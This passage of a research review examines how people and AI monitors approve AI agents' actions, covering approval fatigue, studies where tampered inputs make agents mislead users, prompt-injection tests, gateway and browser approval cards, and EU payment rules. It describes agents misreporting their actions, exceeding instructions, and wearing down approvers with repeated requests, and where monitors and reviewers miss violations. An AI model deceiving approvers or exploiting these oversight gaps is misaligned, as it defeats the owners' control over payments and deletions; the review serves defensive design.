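Much of this performance depended on lineage tracking. In a separate set of scripted cases, the monitor recognised 86.2% of cumulative violations with lineage tracking, 60.0% without it, and 20.0% when the researchers removed its entire memory of earlier steps. The monitor also depends on a complete record. When parts were missing, it recognised 63.8% of cumulative violations, and blocking every unknown action reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed to 76.7%. Many real tools would leave such gaps because they don't report all their effects.

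The researchers conclude that the gate should handle the cases a program can decide and pass uncertain ones to a person, with an explanation of what is missing. This would also give people fewer requests to read. But those requests would be the hardest ones, and the volunteers' results on cases of average difficulty may overstate how well people would do on them.

### When unsafe requests are rare

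Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe. In ordinary use the share would probably be much smaller, so a smaller proportion of refusals would be right. With the ledger, participants refused 91 of 120 unsafe requests (75.8%) and 17 of 120 sound ones (14.2%). The table applies these rates to 1,000 requests.

| Unsafe requests per 1,000 | Unsafe requests refused | Sound requests refused | Share of refusals that are right |
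|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 379 | 71 | 84% |
| 10 | 7.6 | 140 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 142 | 0.5% |

If one request in 1,000 were unsafe, people would refuse about 142 sound requests per 1,000 and, on average, fewer than one unsafe request, or about 187 mistaken refusals for every unsafe action stopped. If each mistaken refusal cost €5 in wasted time, the refusals would save money only if an unsafe action cost more than about €930. Losing a company's database easily costs more than that, but an unwanted €12 subscription doesn't. At the median reading speed, 1,000 decisions would also take about nine hours with the ledger, compared with four and a half with the short description.

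Showing people less detail would not improve the ratio of sound requests refused to unsafe ones stopped. With the short description, people would refuse 83 sound requests and stop 0.45 unsafe ones, or about 185 to one, and the ratios for the other two screens are similar. The fuller screens led participants to refuse more unsafe requests and more sound ones, in roughly the same proportion. Fewer unsafe actions would therefore run, but a refusal would be no more likely to be correct.

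The monitor did better than this in its scripted cases, where it would have blocked 7 of 120 sound actions and 113 of 120 unsafe ones. At those rates, if one action in 1,000 were unsafe, it would block about 58 sound actions and, on average, 0.94 unsafe ones per 1,000. The comparison is only rough because the volunteers judged different cases.

All these figures assume that people would refuse the same share of requests when unsafe ones are rare, which is doubtful. Someone who sees an unsafe request every other time expects problems and looks for them. After several hundred sound requests in a row, the same person might approve almost everything. They would refuse far fewer than 142 sound requests, but would probably also miss the unsafe one more often than the volunteers did. The researchers expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend experiments that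 vary how often violations occur.

The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on what happens next. If refusing cancels the task, 142 mistaken refusals are a serious nuisance. If it only makes the software fetch the invoice or the agent explain itself, each one may waste a minute.

### Noticing that an agent is misleading

Participants in an approval experiment know that some requests may be bad. To avoid this, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary work to do with an agent, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or planning a trip, without revealing that the experiment was about deception. Each participant completed three of nine tasks. In every task, the researchers had tampered with something the agent read, remembered or used, so that the agent misled the user or acted against their interests.

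Each participant received one of three warnings. The mildest was a general notice at the start, and the next was a small reminder beside each of the agent's replies. The strongest was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

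Participants noticed something wrong in 8.6% of the deceptions with the opening notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer could correctly describe what had happened, 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. The researchers knew where the deceptions were, so they could show the alert at the right moment. In practice, a detector would sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss attacks.

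The paper presents these rates as shares of participants, but they appear to be shares of completed tasks. As a share of participants, the overall rate of 14.1% would mean that 43 people noticed an attack, but another table counts 85 (28%). The text also describes three groups of about 100, while the tables list 183 people who saw the notice and 60 who saw each of the stronger warnings. If the researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, some of the difference between the warnings could come from differences between the people in each group.

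The alert helped most when participants could easily check the output. For a cover letter, the noticing rate rose from 6.3% with the notice to 40% with the alert, and for a web search it rose from 9.8% to 50%. For travel plans and email, which take longer to check, the rate reached only 15% with the alert. An approval screen that only displays the warning "this payment may be wrong" would therefore probably help the owner less than one that also shows the invoice.

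Participants with IT or coding expertise noticed less often than the others with every warning, for example 6.8% against 9.6% with the opening notice. Gaps this small could be due to chance, and the paper doesn't test them. Li and colleagues suggest that experts judge the quality of what an agent produces but trust the way it works. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of the time and everyone else 10.7%, a difference the paper reports as significant. Before the tasks, 75.3% of participants felt sure that they could recognise problems with AI, but they noticed no more often than the rest.

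People who distrusted the agent's output during a task noticed deception 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% of those who trusted it. This doesn't prove that distrust helps people notice deception, since noticing something odd would itself reduce trust. Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the deception often trusted agents more afterwards, and some took these warnings as a sign that the system was looking after them. An approval request could reassure people in the same way, even if they don't read it.

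The experiment measured what people noticed, not what they approved. Someone can notice a problem and carry on, or refuse a request for an unrelated reason, so a noticing rate of 8.6% doesn't mean that people would approve 91.4% of unsafe payments.

### Faster checks and unwarranted confidence

Other researchers have tried to make checking easier by improving the record of the agent's actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one study, a participant added side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, although the browser on the same screen showed only two of them in the cart.

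Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the youth price, it usually estimated one. The estimate looked like any other number in the calculation, and only three of the six participants who were given one noticed.

The researchers then compared several ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants recognised about 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and about 65% with a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. These figures are only loosely comparable because each design was tested on different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Grigorev reasoned similarly when he let `terraform destroy` run.

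In the final study, participants judged four answers with an ordinary log and four with an improved version of the list. Half the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified an error, they took 230 seconds with the list and 271 with the log. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the list and 35 with the log. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the list helped them recognise two more right answers but no more wrong ones. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 with the log.

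Part of this false confidence may have arisen because the researchers based the list on the agent's own log. If the log falsely claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick, so participants saw the agent's account in a tidier and more convincing form. A payment screen with a green tick beside "amount matches invoice" would have the same fault if the agent supplied the tick.

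Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tried a way for users to check an agent's answer against the original web pages. After the agent finishes a web task, the system picks out the pages the answer depends on, reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the relevant parts. In one example, an agent looking for a cheap apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park. The user could see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

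The system gives users less to read because most of an agent's log is irrelevant to its answer. In 96 recorded tasks, the agents took an average of about 12 steps, of which only three contained evidence for the answer. A language model chooses the pages, which adds another source of error. About 80% of the pages it chose were relevant, and it found 86% of all the relevant pages. If an agent answered without consulting any page, the system would have no pages to show, which would warn the user.

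Fourteen people used the system's evidence pages for four tasks and an ordinary interface with source links for another four. When they reached the correct answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the evidence pages and 168 without. They answered correctly in 82.1% of tasks with the evidence pages and 75.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with the evidence pages and 17 of 28 without. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with the evidence pages, much more than their accuracy did.

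Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants used the pages to check the answer independently, while others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps. The researchers were present and asked participants for correct answers, so people at home would probably check less.

In both experiments, the new displays saved time and made people more confident, but didn't clearly improve accuracy. Saving time is still worthwhile, since people are more likely to do a check that takes two minutes than one that takes three. But users' confidence is poor evidence that a display works. A developer who asked customers whether they felt well informed would have preferred the new display in both experiments.

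In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found the same gap between confidence and accuracy with a coding agent. Thirty-six participants worked on programming tasks in which the agent delivered correct code, code that visibly failed a set of checks, or code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, either because their own checks were too general to expose the defect or because they misread evidence of it. A wrong amount is also a silent defect when it appears in both the agent's sentence and the pending call.

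The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) delegated fairly small tasks, which made the work easier to review later and meant they did not have to watch the agent. Most of them worked for one technology company, so their habits may not be typical. For a bank transfer, evidence pages like those in *HANSEL* would have to appear before the approval. The page to reopen would be the invoice, with the amount, date and payee highlighted.

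### Approval fatigue and how often to ask

Asking for approval more often gives people more chances to catch an error, but it can also make them pay less attention to each request. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews with 12 regular AI users suggest how this approval fatigue develops. One user checked an agent's work at first, but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix something. Some knew they had stopped checking and considered it sensible for unimportant work, while others realised only after something went wrong.

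None of these experiments measured how attention declines over time, so it is not known whether it fades after 20 requests or after 500. The ledger's volunteers made 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and participants in *Are You Sure?* completed three tasks. A direct test would have to give people hundreds of requests over several weeks, plant errors in a few, and compare how many errors people caught early and late.

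In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treated the choice of when to check an agent's work as a matter of saving time. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. The most common fault was that the action an agent listed didn't match what it had done. In one travel task, the agent listed a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9. Seven of the eight people disliked checking the work only at the end, because by then they had to search the whole history for the first mistake. But checking every step seemed to defeat the purpose of using an agent.

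The researchers therefore built a model that chooses when the agent should stop and ask. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is correct, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(no error) · *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) · [*d*(*m*) + *r*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *c* is the time the user needs for the check. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end. The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* at which the first error could occur. For each, *d*(*m*) is the time the user needs to find and correct the error, and *r*(*m*) is the time the agent needs to redo the work from there. If the agent gets each step right with a known probability, *P*(no error) is the product of those probabilities. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule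 with the shortest total time.

In the researchers' five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and an 85% to 90% chance for each of the other three. After the user confirms step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2 and 3, and the agent then runs to the end without further checks. The model schedules checks more often where errors are likely and would take long to repair.

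Forty-eight people tried the model's schedule of intermediate checks in simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they could check only at the end. Thirty-nine of them preferred the intermediate checks. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent made its mistake early, but made the task 4.5% longer when the mistake came late.

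These results come only from tasks that contained an error. Each participant also completed one error-free task so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time, but the comparison excludes it. When the agent makes no mistake, an intermediate check can only add time, so checks would save less time, or none, with an agent that rarely makes mistakes. The model can account for this because it prompts for checks less often when the agent is more accurate.

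It also assumes that the user recognises an error whenever the agent stops to ask. In the other experiments, people often didn't. If the user confirms a wrong amount at one checkpoint, the model treats everything up to that point as correct. An early mistaken approval could make a later error harder to find, because the user would start looking from the wrong place.

For payments and deletions, the model's more serious limitation is that it counts only time. It measures a mistake by the minutes needed to find it and repeat the work, which leaves out irreversible losses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding money and risk to the calculation. They also propose studying mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. An accounting agent might then read and sort a hundred invoices without interruption but always stop before paying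 one.

Users may not choose such a schedule themselves. Participants wanted more checks for tasks that felt important, such as planning a trip, and fewer for tasks that seemed trivial, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at the shopping task. An owner who considers paying invoices routine may likewise choose the setting with the fewest approval requests.

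## Tests of approval screens built from the actual action

When an agent asks for approval less often, what each request shows matters more. An agent's account of an action can be false because the agent made a mistake or repeated hostile text, so researchers have built approval screens that take their contents from the pending action instead. Three prototypes from 2026 cover different kinds of action: Agent Step-Up, by Kodathala and colleagues, covers tool calls such as payments, emails and deletions; the Verifiable Action Card, by Irshad and colleagues, covers web browser actions; and Weng's prototype covers terminal commands. None of the three projects tested its screen on people. Their results come from simulated approvers, language models and counts of what the software flagged.

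### One payment through Agent Step-Up

Agent Step-Up puts a program called a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs on a separate computer and holds the logins for the bank and other services, so the agent can't pay anyone without it. Suppose the agent has read Acme's invoice and tries to pay €1,840.

1. The agent submits the pending call, which contains the payment tool, Acme's account, the sum of €1,840 and a memo with the invoice number. It can attach an explanation in its own words.
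2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, so that the same call always produces the same text. It rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list and any call with more than one amount. It adds the user, the session and an expiry time, and leaves out the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes a digest of this text, a short code that works like a fingerprint. An amount of €1,480 would give a completely different digest.
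4. The gateway's policy determines whether to run the call, refuse it or ask the owner. The packaged policy requires a fresh approval once a user's actions within ten minutes exceed five in number or $200 in total, so it would ask about a payment of this size. The gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The owner opens the approval page on their phone. The gateway builds the page from the stored call, so it shows €1,840, Acme's account and the memo. The agent's explanation is folded away under a label that marks it as untrusted.
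6. The owner approves by unlocking a passkey, a secret key held on the phone, and the phone signs the approval.
7. The agent returns with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the call it stored in step 4. If the agent now submits €4,840, the digests differ and the gateway runs nothing.

The phone's signature covers more than the digest. If Δ is the call in standard form and *H* is the function that computes digests, the gateway sends the phone this value to sign:

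*c* = *H*(*label*, *H*(Δ), *id*, *n*, *g*)

The label is a fixed text that identifies the protocol, *id* is the approval's reference number, and *n* is a random number that the gateway uses once. The last item, *g*, is the digest of any standing permission the owner grants at the same time, and is empty here. Since *id* and *n* are new for every request, nobody can reuse Tuesday's signature to approve another €1,840 on Wednesday. The gateway's work takes a few milliseconds, so nearly all the delay is the owner's reading time.

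The card exposes a wrong figure in the agent's sentence, but if the agent has also put that wrong figure, €1,480, in the call, the owner signs for €1,480. Agent Step-Up can't catch that error because it doesn't look up the invoice.

The card for the deletion would show the folder's full location, because the gateway expands shortened paths. The card still wouldn't show which files have no backup.

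### What the formal proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked their design, Agent Step-Up, with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove properties of security protocols and looks for an attack when a proof fails. In their model, the agent is an adversary that can choose any call and any explanation, see everything the gateway returns and send the gateway any message. Tamarin proved, for any number of sessions, that a call runs only if the owner approved that same call beforehand. It also proved that an approval can't be used to run the same call twice. Tamarin returned the expected verdict on 53 statements about Agent Step-Up and several weaker designs, including statements that the researchers expected to be false.

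The proof that the owner approved what ran depends on three assumptions:

- The owner decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the person who holds the phone can register its passkey with the gateway for the first time.
- The approval page shows the same call that it asks the phone to sign. The phone can't check this, because it signs the value *c* without displaying what the value stands for.

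When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. Without the first assumption, the agent in the model explains its call as "send 5 to alice" while the call pays 500 to someone else. The owner believes the explanation and approves. The signature covers the real payment, so anyone who checked it later would find that the owner had signed for 500. Jøsang and AlFayyadh had worried about machines that make people liable for documents they never saw. Here the correct figure is on the screen, but the owner relies on the agent's explanation next to it.

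An administrator can control how phones are registered, and Agent Step-Up requires a one-time code to register one. The accuracy of the approval page depends on protecting the gateway. Whether owners read the trusted part of the card depends on their behavior, so it can't be proved from the software.

### Careful and trusting approvers in simulation

To measure how much the source of the text matters, Kodathala and colleagues replayed tasks from AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks with planted instructions, using 609 combinations of a user's task and an unwanted action. The agent's account always described what the user had asked for, even when the call did something else. A program acted as the approver. A careful version compared everything on the screen with the user's task, while a trusting version accepted the agent's account whenever the screen included it. The table gives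 the share of combinations in which the unwanted action succeeded.

| What the screen showed | Careful approver | Trusting approver |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Payee and amount from the call | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| The whole call, plus the agent's explanation | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| The whole call, without the explanation | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The trusted card cut the success rate of falsely described actions from 0.54 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.65) to 0.03 (0.00 to 0.11) for the careful approver. The actions that still succeeded were ones the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. In the banking tasks, the rate fell from 0.67 to zero.

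The careful approver is a program that already has the correct card to compare with, so it is better than any person. Kodathala and colleagues call this comparison circular and treat the result as the most protection a card could give.

The trusted card helped the trusting approver only after the researchers removed the agent's explanation. The simulation may understate the card's benefit, since the real card collapses the explanation and some people would never open it. Still, the result is a good reason to leave the agent's words off the approval screen for payments. If the owner needs a reason for the payment, it can come from the invoice.

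A screen with only the payee and amount did almost as well as the full card when the approver was careful, and in the banking tasks it let through just 0.01. It did better than the full card with the trusting approver because it left out the agent's explanation. It did worse with a third simulated approver, which overlooks some differences at rates the researchers assumed. When the agent described its actions honestly, this approver let through 0.20 with the short screen and 0.06 with the full card. The short screen doesn't show an email's text or an extra recipient. Payee and amount are most of what the owner needs for the Acme transfer, though the invoice number would help, but they are no use for a deletion.

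A truthful screen doesn't help if the action changes after the owner has approved it. Kodathala and colleagues tested this in a separate set of scripted trials. When an approval covered a whole session rather than a particular call, changing the call after approval succeeded every time, and so did repeating a payment. Neither ever succeeded against Agent Step-Up, because its gateway is designed to run only the call it stored and to run it once.

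Real people may be much less careful than the simulated approver. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one permission prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automatic check, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If it is even roughly right, the first assumption of the proof often fails in practice.

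### Language models as approvers

Some products already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues therefore tested 15 models from nine companies as approvers. Each model received the user's typed request and a view of one action, and had to approve only what the user had asked for. The researchers wrote 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones that might look suspicious, such as a large payment the user had requested.

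The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when judging from the agent's account and 98% when judging from the trusted screen. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with the agent's account and from 90% to 100% with the trusted screen.

In one test, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, but the call also sent a copy to an address the user had never mentioned. All 15 models approved the call when they saw the agent's account, which left out the copy, but all 15 refused when they saw the trusted card, which listed both recipients. In another part of the test, a harmful and a harmless action came with exactly the same account, so no model could have told them apart.

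The models also refused 16% of the harmless actions when they saw the trusted screen, and none when they saw the agent's account. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages and reports. The trusted screen displayed the placeholder, and the agent's account didn't mention it. In 88 of the 103 mistaken refusals, the model objected to the placeholder. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%.

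The other 15 mistaken refusals all concerned one payment, whose memo listed an earlier credit that the user hadn't mentioned in the request. This could easily happen in ordinary bookkeeping. If Acme's €100 credit note reduced the payment to €1,740 and the memo listed the credit, a model might refuse a correct payment because the owner hadn't mentioned the credit.

The placeholder doesn't explain why the models caught so many harmful actions. They cited it in only 81 of their 1,348 correct refusals, and counting all 81 as misses would still leave a detection rate of 92%. The models did worst, at 88%, when the call contained a plausible substitute for the right value, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The bank customers in the 2008 experiment also had trouble with small changes to an account number.

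Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most 2 of each model's 34 decisions. The models behaved more like the careful program than the trusting one, but this doesn't show how people would behave.

There were only 34 actions, all written by the researchers, and the models could check each one against the user's request. A request such as "Pay the Acme invoice" doesn't state an amount, so a model would have no more reason than the owner to refuse a call to pay €1,480.

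A model approver already in use has a similar gap. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes everything the agent wrote about those calls so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve them. The software also removes the tool results, because hostile text often enters through them. So if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a tool result or made it up. It also couldn't tell whether €1,480 came from the invoice.

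When Anthropic also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Giving a model the whole invoice would also mean that anything the sender wrote there could influence its decision. Ordinary code that compares only the two amounts avoids this risk because the surrounding text doesn't affect the comparison.

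### Why the second device made no difference

Agent Step-Up sends its requests to a phone, as banks did with text messages. Kodathala and colleagues compared this with showing the same trusted card on the computer where the agent runs, without a phone or a signature. The results were the same in 137 of 140 groups of scripted trials and in every AgentDojo comparison.

The experiments were unlikely to find a benefit from using a phone, because they never tampered with the computer's display. A phone should help when malicious software controls the computer and can alter the card or press the approval button. The phone's signature also lets an outsider check later which call the owner approved. These are reasonable arguments for approving large transfers on a phone, but the tests don't support them. The tests suggest that a company without such a system would gain most from building the card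 from the actual call, even on the same computer.

The three groups that differed did so because of a convenience feature that only the phone version offered. The owner can tick "allow similar" to approve later actions of the same type. The gateway fixes the recipient, caps the amount, limits uses and sets an expiry time. In a test where the agent tried to use such a permission for a new recipient, the feature cut the failure rate from 0.20 to zero for the approver that sometimes overlooks differences. With a careless approver, which approves 30% of requests unread, the rate rose from 0.30 to 0.70, because one careless approval also covered later actions. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting had the same weakness and apparently lacked the gateway's limits.

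### A card for browser actions

The Verifiable Action Card does in a browser what the gateway does for tool calls. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself. It shows them in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't draw or hide anything, and makes refusal the default answer. The page can still change after the user approves, so the code reads the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser and stops the request if either differs from what the user approved. Agent Step-Up doesn't need this second reading because it runs its stored copy of the call.

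Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 24 scenarios, of which 13 contained an attack and 11 were ordinary tasks such as paying a sum the user had named. Without any confirmation, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time, depending on the language model, according to the paper's abstract and results. Its list of contributions gives 80% to 100%, but the detailed results support the wider range because attacks succeeded 68% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in one large part of the experiment.

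Without confirmation, 78% of attacks succeeded across all models. An ordinary confirmation, which took its text from the button's label, reduced this only to 72%. With the card, no attack succeeded. Agents completed 78% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 80% without confirmation, and the card blocked none of them by mistake.

These results depend heavily on how the test simulated the user. A program played the user and refused every action that the card flagged as risky. The attacks' success rate of zero therefore shows that the card flagged each attack that reached submission, or stopped it when the form changed afterwards. It doesn't measure how often a person would heed the warning. The comparison with ordinary confirmations also used a different simulated user for each method. The one shown ordinary confirmations refused only when the label contained an alarming word that the task didn't,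 such as "delete", while the one shown the card obeyed every warning.

The experiment was also fairly small. It had 293 valid trials across four set-ups, or about 73 per set-up, of which probably around 40 were attacks. If those 40 had been independent, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 7%. Many repeated the same scenarios, so the uncertainty is probably greater.

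The rate of mistaken blocks is the least transferable result. Irshad and colleagues designed the ordinary tasks so that the user always gave the recipient and amount where these mattered. An instruction such as "Pay the Acme invoice" contains no amount, so the card would flag even the correct payment and the simulated user would refuse it. To avoid this, the card would need to accept an amount from the invoice record as well as from the user's instruction.

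### Terminal commands that software cannot explain

Payments and web forms have labelled fields, so software can easily find the payee and the amount, but a terminal command may start a program that does almost anything. Weng's prototype tries to work out a command's effect, including the contents of any script it runs, and shows the user specific dangers such as reading passwords or sending data to another computer. If it can't work out the effect, it shows the user that the effect is unknown. The prototype only does this analysis and ties each approval to one command. Weng assumes that other software intercepts every command and provides a display the agent can't influence.

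Weng tested the analysis on two collections that other people had compiled. Weng took 1,330 commands from the first, which lists ways to misuse common programs. The second contains 28,798 examples of ordinary use.

| What the prototype did | Misuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Flagged the command as one it couldn't explain | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command pass without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

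Weng's definition of consent integrity is supposed to rule out the 133 misuses (10.0%) that passed silently. Not all of them would have done damage. Most wrote files to temporary folders, eight did basic things such as creating a folder, and Weng describes 21 as real gaps in the analysis.

The results for ordinary commands are a bigger problem for anyone using the prototype. It would interrupt them for 95.9% of these commands, usually only to report that it couldn't explain the command. That message carries almost no information about danger. In these two collections, it appeared more often for ordinary commands than for misuses, and misuses passed without a prompt more than twice as often as ordinary commands did. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the ordinary commands come from 6,503 programs, many of them unknown to the prototype, while the misuses come from 478 common ones. A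 warning that names a specific danger is more useful, since it appeared over three times as often for misuses as for ordinary commands.

Weng also wrote 22 deceptive cases for the prototype, and it showed or flagged the danger in all of them. An earlier version had also missed nothing in Weng's own cases but let common misuses through, so Weng tells readers to trust the result from the outside collection. The same caution applies to the other two prototypes, because their developers wrote many of the test cases. The AgentDojo results are stronger in this respect because other researchers created those tasks.

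### Missed risks and needless prompts

Weng's prototype lets a command run without a prompt only if the program is on a trusted list and the analysis finds no danger. All 133 missed misuses ran through trusted programs, while 83.4% of ordinary commands triggered a prompt simply because the program wasn't on the list. Shortening the list would catch more misuses but cause more prompts, and lengthening it would do the opposite. Weng argues that software that examines only the command can balance missed misuses against unnecessary prompts but can't eliminate both.

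Anthropic's reviewer also accepts more misses in exchange for fewer needless blocks. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders the blocked actions. The first check alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions and miss 6.6% of the real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With both checks, needless blocks fall to 0.4%, but misses rise to 17%. The second check can't reduce misses because it can't block an action that the first check let through. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 cases.

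In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Even when a screen displays the command accurately, someone still has to decide whether the user's request covers it. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes actions themselves.

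Clearer rules can reduce both missed violations and false alarms. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that check an agent's tool calls against 28 rules. When each rule came with examples and counterexamples, one model's detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and its false alarms fell from 77 to 12 out of 252 harmless actions. Detection improved for all 23 models in this comparison, and false alarms fell for 21. Beno works for the company Agent Approve and used artificial tool calls, so results may be weaker in real work. For a bookkeeping agent, a rule such as "ask before paying a new account" could include the example of an old supplier whose bank details have changed.

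Kodathala and colleagues simulated what happens when each prompt makes a user more likely to approve the next one. Unwanted actions succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked and in 35% when it asked about everything. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, the figure was 31%, and most of those successes came from actions it no longer asked about. The ranking changed when the researchers assumed a different rate of fatigue, so developers can't use the simulation to choose a policy. It does show that asking about fewer actions helps only if the system still asks about the dangerous ones.

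An agent can also wear down the approver by asking repeatedly. Agent Step-Up allows one open request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. With the simulated approver that overlooks some differences, repeated requests still got an unwanted action approved in 45% to 60% of trials, compared with every trial when the limits were removed.

Anthropic's study of paid testers provides some evidence of how quickly real people tire. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been less cautious from the start. If fatigue explains even part of the drop, a developer who adds prompts to catch more risks can't assume that the needless ones are harmless. At Weng's rate of 95.9%,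 a user would reach 50 prompts after about 52 ordinary commands.

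## Payment rules, protocols and agent frameworks in use

European payment law already requires a kind of trusted approval screen. When someone pays online from a bank account or card in the EU, the payment provider must usually apply strong customer authentication, which combines two independent proofs of identity, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. A rule called dynamic linking ties the resulting authentication code to one payment. The rule predates today's AI agents, but it also protects people whose agents have filled in the transfer form.

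### Dynamic linking

The rule is Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. It gives payment providers four duties:

1. They must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. They must generate a code that is specific to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
3. They may accept only a code that corresponds to that original amount and payee.
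4. They must ensure that any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

Providers must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen against tampering at every stage. These duties come close to Weng's conditions for consent integrity, but they cover only two facts about the payment.

If the agent writes "€1,480 to Acme" but enters €1,840 in the transfer form, the bank's app shows €1,840, so the owner may notice the difference. If malicious software then raises the amount to €4,840, the code stops working. But if the agent writes €1,480 in both its message and the form, the bank meets every duty in Article 5 by showing €1,480, even if the invoice is for a different amount, because the rule doesn't require the bank to check the invoice.

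The code doesn't have to cover the payment reference either. If the agent enters the wrong invoice number, the code stays valid, and Acme may credit the money to the wrong bill.

The gap is larger when a payer approves several payments at once, because the code must be specific to the total and the payees but not to each payee's share. Suppose the owner owes Acme €1,840 and another supplier €620, for a total of €2,460. If the agent enters €1,480 for Acme and €980 for the other supplier, the total and the payees stay the same, so a code for the correct batch would also be valid for the wrong one. A bank can also protect the individual amounts, but an owner who checks only the total would miss this error.

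Dynamic linking applies only where the provider uses strong customer authentication. The same regulation lets providers skip that authentication in some cases, including payments to payees on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries. An owner who adds Acme to that list may stop seeing the bank's request.

Article 5 also can't make payers check what the bank shows them, which many participants in the 2008 text-message experiment failed to do.

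European payment law uses the word "agent" in an older sense. The Payment Services Directive, in its consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2025), excludes certain payments made through a "commercial agent", an intermediary with authority to negotiate or conclude a sale or purchase for someone else. A program that fills in a transfer form would not normally qualify, so using one shouldn't take a payment outside the rules. The European Commission's proposal for a regulation to replace much of the directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)367* (2023), keeps the exclusion, though the final text may differ.

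### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Dynamic linking protects a single payment while the payer is there to approve it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is meant to record what the payer wanted to buy and to let an agent make a purchase later within agreed limits, neither of which dynamic linking does.

AP2 relies on mandates, signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. CMSWire's *Google Pushes Standards for Agentic AI Commerce With AP2* describes the original pair, an "intent mandate" for the user's request and a "cart mandate" for the chosen items. The roadmap for AP2 limited that first version to purchases with the user present, using cards and similar payment methods. Version 0.2, described in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two different kinds of mandate:

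- The checkout mandate records what the user is buying. The agent gives it to the merchant.
- The payment mandate records the payee, the amount and the card or account. The agent gives it to the company that supplies the payment details, such as a bank or digital wallet, which may share it with the card network.

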